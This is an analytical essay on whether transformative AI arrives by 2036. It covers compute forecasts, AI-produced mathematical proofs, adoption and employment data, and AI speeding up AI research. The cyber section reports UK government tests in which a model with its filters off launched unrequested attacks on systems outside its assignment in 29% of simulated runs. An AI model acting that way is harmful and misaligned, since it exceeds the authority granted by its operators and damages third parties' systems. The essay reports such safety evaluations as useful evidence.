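In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Finding better methods takes experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In the long run, efficiency therefore keeps growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments does too.

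Between 2019 and 2025, both task length and compute grew at roughly constant rates. In their model this is possible only if the horizon is a power of effective compute, *Y* = *k*(*AC*)^γ, where *k* and γ are constants. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of total research compute

(The growth rates are logarithmic.) If compute growth halves, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

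They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for differences in training data. They don't consider this decisive, because there were only two families and the curve flattened somewhat at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, AI completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

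A rough version of the calculation shows why a slowdown delays harder targets more. It again starts from April 2026 and assumes that task length doubles every seven months until January 2029 and every fourteen months after that.

| Target | No slowdown | Slowdown from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | September 2029 | April 2030 |
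| One year, 50% success | May 2030 | September 2031 |
| One year, 80% success | October 2031 | June 2034 |

AI reaches the easiest target before the slowdown starts, but half of the doublings needed for the hardest target come after it starts. These dates are earlier than those of Whitfill and colleagues mainly because models released since their paper have exceeded the seven-month trend.

Those models are also a problem for the theory. Task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, more than twice the long-run rate, and the theory can explain this only if research compute also grew correspondingly faster. METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Naam notes that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which makes it weaker evidence about the whole field. Another possible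 explanation is that developers were expanding training on checkable problems from a very small base, which would produce a few years of unusually fast progress before a return to something nearer the old rate.

### The yearly chance before and after 2030

If AI progress slows when growth in compute slows, the chance of developing transformative AI in a given year should be highest in the next few years. Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires, so the chance each year depends on how much of the range of possible requirements developers pass through that year. They will pass through more of it while compute is growing quickly.

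Suppose the yearly chance is 6% from 2027 to 2030. Compute growth then drops from 3.6-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, which is a third of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, methods also improve a third as fast, so the yearly chance falls to about 2%:

P(by end of 2036) = 1 − 0.94⁴ × 0.98⁶ ≈ 31%

| Yearly chance after 2030 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2036, if not by 2030 |
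|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2% | 22% | 31% | 11% |
| Stays at 6% | 22% | 46% | 31% |

The 6% starting figure is only an example, but the pattern holds for other values. With a slowdown, about 70% of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 falls in the first four of the ten years. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore become much more sceptical about 2036 if 2030 passes without transformative AI, while someone who expects a constant yearly chance should lower their estimate much less.

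The peak could come after compute growth slows, because companies may take years to make full use of the data centres they have already built. A forecaster who is sure that transformative AI requires reliable work on year-long projects should expect little chance of it before the early 2030s, and in the slowdown example AI can do such work reliably only in 2034. The yearly chance may not fall at all if AI can do enough of the research to keep methods improving without much more compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption.

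## 2025 and 2026: how far present systems meet the definition, and the case for slow change

Task length and computing power are indirect evidence about transformative AI. Karnofsky's three descriptions of it are a more direct test, because the systems of late 2026 already do things that most forecasters expected much later. No system clearly fits any of the descriptions, but the systems fall short of each in a different way.

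### Mathematics and the science description

The strongest evidence that AI could do human scientists' work unaided, as the science description requires, comes from pure mathematics.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model proved that they can. A smooth force acting on a fluid initially at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the proof together and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

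The agents supplied the mathematics, but people still did much of the managing. OpenAI's staff began the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff passed on its solution and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect and share the groups' most useful ideas.

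GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports the problem as solved but notes some controversy over the result. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, calls the problem "apparently" solved. The institute's rules require a long review.

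A Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the translation into Lean may contain a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot corrected the mistake without being asked, and Lean accepted the result.

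They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five, and another bound differs in content and proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

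In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published a month later, OpenAI announced results on hundreds more open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every one was produced by a single agent answering a single prompt. People still chose the problems, but each result needed far less management than Navier–Stokes had.

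Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions in 63% of the 372 cases. That is about 234 solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. No human mathematician has solved open problems at close to that rate, although some of these solutions may fail when checked. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

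The most thorough outside check so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind most of particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They explain that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish the claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

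| Result | Checked by late November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Lean accepts the formal proof | The prize institute's review, and the proof as written |
| 372 groups of results | Complete Lean proofs for 42% when released | Whether formal statements match the problems, and the results without complete Lean proofs |
| Yang–Mills existence | Five physicists accept the formal theorem | A full human understanding of the 1,147-page written proof |

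Even if every result holds up, mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI. Somebody has already stated the problem, a computer can often check the answer, and nobody has to build or measure anything. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

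The evidence from laboratory science is weaker. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude was helping human scientists with a discovery already well under way. Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped, so neither account describes Claude doing research alone.

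Karnofsky's definition allows for AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. But no one has shown that present systems can choose worthwhile questions, carry a project through months of ambiguous experiments, and produce a technology that matters.

### Jobs: ability and use

The jobs description covers the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, in 2016. Farming employed around a quarter of the world's workers that year, and many others drove, built, cooked, cleaned or cared for people. Present AI can't do most of that work, so the wages version is easier to meet. A system that could do 90% of knowledge work, valued by wages, would meet the wages version only if knowledge work accounted for at least 56% (0.5/0.9) of the world's wages.

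Present systems also cannot do 90% of knowledge work. The best models complete benchmark tasks that take people many hours, but in Naam's data from OpenAI, AI reached 80% reliability only on employees' tasks of about 16 minutes. According to Todd, people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and most of that was presumably help with part of a job.

### Adoption, output and employment

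The Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of firms is the broadest measure of AI adoption in the United States. In July 2026, 22% of firms reported using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If that rate of half a percentage point a month continued, half of firms would use AI by early 2031 and about 85% by the end of 2036. But the survey counts any use, so a firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a department.

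In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' impressions, and profits are an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness, because competition may lead companies to pass the savings on to customers.

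In software, the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing a finished program. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured several stages of this process. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple bottleneck could produce those numbers. Suppose writing code takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of:

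1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. Then even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, then test and fix it. The calculation generously treats more activity as faster work, though some of the extra code may be useless. It also assumes that AI never learns to do the other 64% of the work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to study AI's effect on employment. In their August 2026 update, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Payroll data is better evidence than employers' opinions because it records whom they pay, but it can't fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.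 The pattern fits AI taking over simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners.

GDP and employment figures don't yet show a large effect, as Todd found, but the effect of even fairly successful AI would be hard to see at this level of use. If the 5.7% of tasks done with AI each took 30% less time, the saving would be about 1.7% of all working time. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, that would add a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide. The figures rule out an economic transformation already under way, but they provide very little evidence about the next ten years.

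### Cyber capability and the third description

Among the AI-centred technologies that might meet Karnofsky's third description, official assessments have changed most for cyber capability. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version before release with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on systems outside its assignment, compared with 6% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

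These tests show that AI could do serious harm, but that is a much lower standard than changing civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A wave of cyberattacks might cost a great deal and still leave most of the economy unchanged. Karnofsky himself wrote that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depended on how events unfolded.

Of the three descriptions, present systems come closest to meeting the one about science. AI already does original work in mathematics at or above the level of experts, and the description doesn't require cheap robots or wide adoption. To meet it, AI would have to do the same in biology, materials science or engineering, and there is no settled evidence that this has begun.

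### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't deny that AI will eventually matter a great deal. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because a technology has to pass through several stages that move at different speeds:

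- **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as better language models.
- **Application.** Companies turn the methods into products that work for a particular purpose.
- **Adoption.** People and organisations start to use the products, and then slowly change their habits, rules and jobs to get the full benefit.

Invention can therefore progress very fast while most of the economy hardly changes. One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Hospitals that have had experiences like this are right to adopt such tools slowly.

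They also argue that slow adoption holds back invention. AI can learn some skills only through practice in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Developers of driverless cars had to collect experience on public roads over many years, expanding only as the safety record improved. AI that negotiates contracts or treats patients may have to learn the same way. This part of their argument bears most on the 2036 estimate, because the rest concerns when AI has its effects, not when it is developed.

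Scott Alexander gives the best reply to the case for slow change in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. Computers were adopted slowly partly because each firm needed technicians, security specialists and custom software. Sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself, starting the day after the customer signs the contract, and could plan the staff's training. Earlier technologies couldn't install themselves, so their history may be a poor guide. He accepts that regulation is a very strong argument for slow change, but points out that it has delayed the driverless taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

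Both sides can point to events since April 2025. AI's mathematical ability improved far faster than its use in the economy, as one would expect if the stages are separate. The Census figures and the software study also seem to show slow adoption. But Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage. The $100 billion yearly revenue rate that OpenAI and Anthropic reached by July 2026 is only about a third of 1% of American output, but it shows that many customers are paying for AI before the slow changes in habits and rules have happened.

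Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks are now weaker for mathematics. They argued that exam scores exaggerate ability, since lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Todd had likewise expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. It may be larger in work without a clear test of success, such as most legal work.

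### Abilities that may be missing

Some critics think models lack something that better products and more adoption can't supply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the main missing ability is continual learning. A new employee may be of little use for months but improves by remembering corrections and noticing what works. A language model normally starts each session with the same parameters, however often users have corrected it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student could learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

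Defenders of current methods can reply that notes may largely make up for a lack of continual learning if the reader is very capable and can read thousands of pages at once. The Navier–Stokes agents worked roughly like this. None of them learned permanently from the others' attempts, but staff kept collecting the useful results and passing them on. That was enough for a four-day project with a precise goal, but the project is weaker evidence about a job in which someone spends two years learning what a particular client will accept. One of Alexander's own reasons for expecting AGI later is that notes may not be an adequate substitute for continual learning.

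Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, also mentions continual learning, but he puts more weight on reliability. Drawing on his work on driverless cars, he says that each extra nine, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. The need for those nines is easy to see in a job with 50 steps, all of which have to go right:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
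|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used similar arithmetic against language models. If a model makes an unrecoverable error with probability *e* at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. He also argues that predicting text doesn't give a system a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. In September 2026 he was still telling the French site Alliancy that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

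The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't notice and fix its errors. With a 1% error rate, a task of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds. If the model catches and fixes 99 of every 100 errors, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. Agents solving Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, and they would almost certainly have failed if their mistakes had accumulated. This is strong evidence against this version of the argument. A narrower version survives, because the agents could test their mathematics as they went, and much other work can't be tested this way. LeCun's point about the physical world has also held up better, since robots have improved more slowly than software.

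Patel and Karpathy gave dates that imply better than even odds of the AI they described by 2036, although these critics are often grouped with people who think transformative AI by then is very unlikely. In 2025 Patel gave about even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, across all white-collar work. That implies about 66% by 2036, under the constant yearly chance used earlier. Karpathy put AGI about a decade away in October 2025, which implies a little over 50%. He also expected it to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year, so he disagrees with the enthusiasts more about the effects than about the date.

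LeCun's position is harder to convert into a probability. If he is right, spending on ever larger language models won't produce human-level intelligence, and someone must first develop another approach. But transformative AI may not require general human-level intelligence, and researchers, including LeCun, are already working on alternatives.

### The history of claims that AI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to how people argue about the subject. They call those who expect AGI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and divide them into a strong camp, which treats the change as certain, and a weak camp, which treats it as probable. They think the transformationalists' dispute with sceptics is largely about history and philosophy, so technical expertise can't settle it. The dispute depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology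 and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

Fisher and Severini trace the strong view back to the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s he extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. More recent writers extrapolated from computer chips instead. Nick Bostrom turned to expert surveys for firmer evidence, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed the same ideas. If so, the surveys repeat the old belief in a more scientific form.

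One argument for slow change is that the future may be a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stalls even as people keep having new ideas. Proponents cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, the world has to double its research effort over the same period just to keep progress steady. Extending an exponential curve assumes that this extra effort will continue.

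Their criticism is strongest against the claim that AGI is inevitable, and much weaker against a claim like Karnofsky's, which needs only a one in ten chance that the necessary conditions hold. Most of the methods covered so far also don't rely on a law of history. Cotra's model, for instance, can give a later date if spending or chip prices stop following their trends. The demand for modesty applies to sceptics as well, since a probability of 1% by 2036 is also a confident claim about the long-term course of technology. Fisher and Severini partly accept this. They describe how Theodore Modis, a leading critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a flattening curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but it has reached about 92%.

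Some of the economic arguments they cite have also become less convincing. Daron Acemoglu warned that AI that learns from people's behaviour won't do better than people. That may be true of imitation alone, but developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, and the mathematical results go beyond anything the models could have copied. The bottleneck argument remains more convincing, as the gap between code written and software released suggests.

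Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI helps to bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is coming will race to build it first. This is a good reason for governments not to treat AI development as inevitable, but it is also a reason to expect AGI sooner. People who believe in AGI have already invested enormous sums in it, and forecasters have to account for that money whether or not the belief was reasonable.

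### High odds of development, low odds of effect

Much of the disagreement disappears when the development of AI and its effect are estimated separately, as in Alexander's 2026 figures. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge work, is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

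A straight line between his last two dates gives about a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by then, AGI has to arrive early enough to spread. The calculation below assumes that the time it takes to spread doesn't depend on when it arrives, and that probabilities rise evenly between his dates.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Years left by end of 2036 | Chance of spreading in time | Product |
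|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2027 | 25% | 9 | 46% | 11.6% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 8 down to 2 | 31% on average | 7.9% |
| 2035 or 2036 | 4.5% | 1 or 0 | 4% on average | 0.2% |
| Total | 54.5% | | | 19.7% |

Someone can therefore think AGI by 2036 is more likely than not and still give only a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by then. More than half of that 20% comes from the possibility that AGI arrives by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, the chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2036 falls to about 11%, while the chance of AGI by then is still about 39%.

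The two events may be linked, because very capable AI might arrive early and also be unusually good at organising its own adoption. In the extreme case, where the earliest arrivals always come with the shortest gaps, the 20% rises to about 36%, still well below 55%. Alexander's median estimate is that only four years separate AGI from AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices.

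## 2023 to 2026: whether AI can speed up AI research

Within days of training a model, an AI company can use it to help develop the next one, even if AI spreads slowly elsewhere. If this makes research faster, and faster research produces models that are even better at research, progress could accelerate while most workplaces change little. This is the research feedback loop. Many people call its extreme form, in which AI builds its own successor without help, recursive self-improvement.

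Few assumptions affect the 2036 estimate as much as whether AI can speed up AI research. Suppose the remaining work would take 15 years at the pace of late 2026, with transformative AI arriving at the end of 2041. If research becomes 2.5 times as fast from the end of 2030, the last 11 years of work take 4.4 years, and the arrival date moves to spring 2035. The feedback loop between AI and AI research could also keep progress going when growth in computing power slows, which in the earlier example raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 31% to 46%. Sarma and colleagues consider the effect of AI on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

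### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's biological anchors by letting AI do some of the research before AGI exists. By AGI he meant AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The model repeats five steps:

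1. Calculate the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.
2. Convert this into the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and that 10³² would be enough for 20% of tasks.
3. Work out how much AI adds to research. If it does a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research by 1/(1 − *x*). Companies can also run far more AI workers than they could hire people, so the gain may be as large as 1/(1 − *x*)³.
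4. Convert the extra research into better software and chips. Each doubling of all the money ever spent on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.
5. Go back to the first step with the new software, chips and budget.

The exponent of 3 comes from his guess about how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Smallest gain in research | Largest gain |
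|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The most uncertain input is the 10,000-fold gap between the two levels of AI. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested a factor of only about 100. He thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

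Under Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help. When he varied all the inputs together, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. The model's median date for AGI, 2043, is ten years earlier than Cotra's, partly because he assumed larger budgets.

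For AGI to arrive by the end of 2036, AI would have to reach the 20% level by early 2034 if the crossing takes the median time. If it takes 7.6 years, AI would have to reach that level by spring 2029, and Davidson's simulation gave a one in five chance that the crossing would take even longer. He left out data shortages and the delay between building a system and using it, both of which would slow the crossing. He also kept Cotra's estimate of the rate of software progress, which turned out to be far too low.

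### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Early gains from AI could still fade, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whether the gains fade depends on what economists call the return to research. The return is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

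Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the return is *r*, the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers are working on it. So:

time for next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for last doubling

Each doubling is faster than the one before only if *r* is greater than 1. In other words, each doubling of research input has to produce more than one doubling of software efficiency. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

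| Return, *r* | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 7.3 years | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes under six years with a return of 1.25 and almost 25 years with a return of 0.8, although the two cases look similar for the first couple of years. With returns above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency, so it must stop applying at some point.

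The actual return seems close to the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which software efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. That gives a return of about 1, compared with Davidson's 1.25. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the return is above or below the line. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree so much about the loop because the studies so far rely on flawed data and models.

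AI's ability to speed up AI research could still matter for 2036 if the return is below 1. A return that low rules out acceleration that sustains itself on a fixed number of chips, but AI could still make research two or three times as fast for several years while companies keep adding chips. That speedup alone could move the arrival of transformative AI from the early 2040s to 2036 or earlier.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

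The calculation so far treats research as if it needed only researchers. But researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A million AIs doing research with no more chips than a thousand people had might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase the computing power they use per researcher. When it is above 1, extra thinking can largely replace experiments, for instance because researchers choose them more carefully or run them on smaller models. When it is below 1, the scarcer ingredient limits the whole. A standard formula, with equal weight on computing power *K* and researchers *L*, is:

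research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. Holding computing power fixed gives:

| Elasticity, σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | about 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software progress on fixed chips could then explode only if each advance made further advances easier at a very fast rate. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still a return greater than 1.

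They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power, how that mix changes with prices shows how easily one can replace the other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes.

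Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and counted how many experiments close to the size of the best current model a company could afford. Such experiments need more computing power as models grow, so each one got more expensive even though computing power got cheaper, and its price rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

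The second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result also has a problem, because adding the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the answer if the original model was right. Their data also don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements.

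So the study doesn't settle the question, and the answer may depend on the kind of research. Someone who makes a program run faster can test it in minutes, while the benefits of a new network design may appear only in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in methods helped large models much more than small ones. If future improvements follow the same pattern, they will be worth less once training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn a lot just by asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

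### What companies and outsiders found in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. But these companies have a stake in the answer, and outsiders can check few of their figures.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where it works entirely alone. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and level 3 or above for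 more than 90%. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic reported this figure itself, and Claude helped to produce it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude overrated its own contribution, the figure would be too high, though it is harder to see why that error would grow so much in six months.

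Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects transformative AI to arrive late should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If the index kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% around February 2027. But the remaining tasks are probably harder, and a person still supervises the work Claude leads.

Anthropic's other figures are smaller the more directly they measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the code Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026, while staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its overall progress. All three figures are self-reported. They fit the pattern in ordinary software, where far more code led to only somewhat more finished programs. According to The Next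 Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people's capacity to review code had become the bottleneck.

Davidson's formula gives a similar answer. If AI fully automated 26% of research tasks, research would become between 1.35 and 2.5 times as fast. Supervision reduces the gain on those tasks, while Claude's help with most of the other tasks adds to the overall speed-up. An overall speed-up of less than two is therefore compatible with the 26% figure and doesn't show that the index is meaningless.

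OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

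An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival version of their own work. Still, the agents failed to turn a question into a finding that experts accept, which is the part of research we can learn least about from the 26% figure.

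Anthropic has some contrary evidence on research judgement. It compared Claude's choices of the next step in a project with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Choosing the next step is easier than directing a whole project, but it is part of the same skill.

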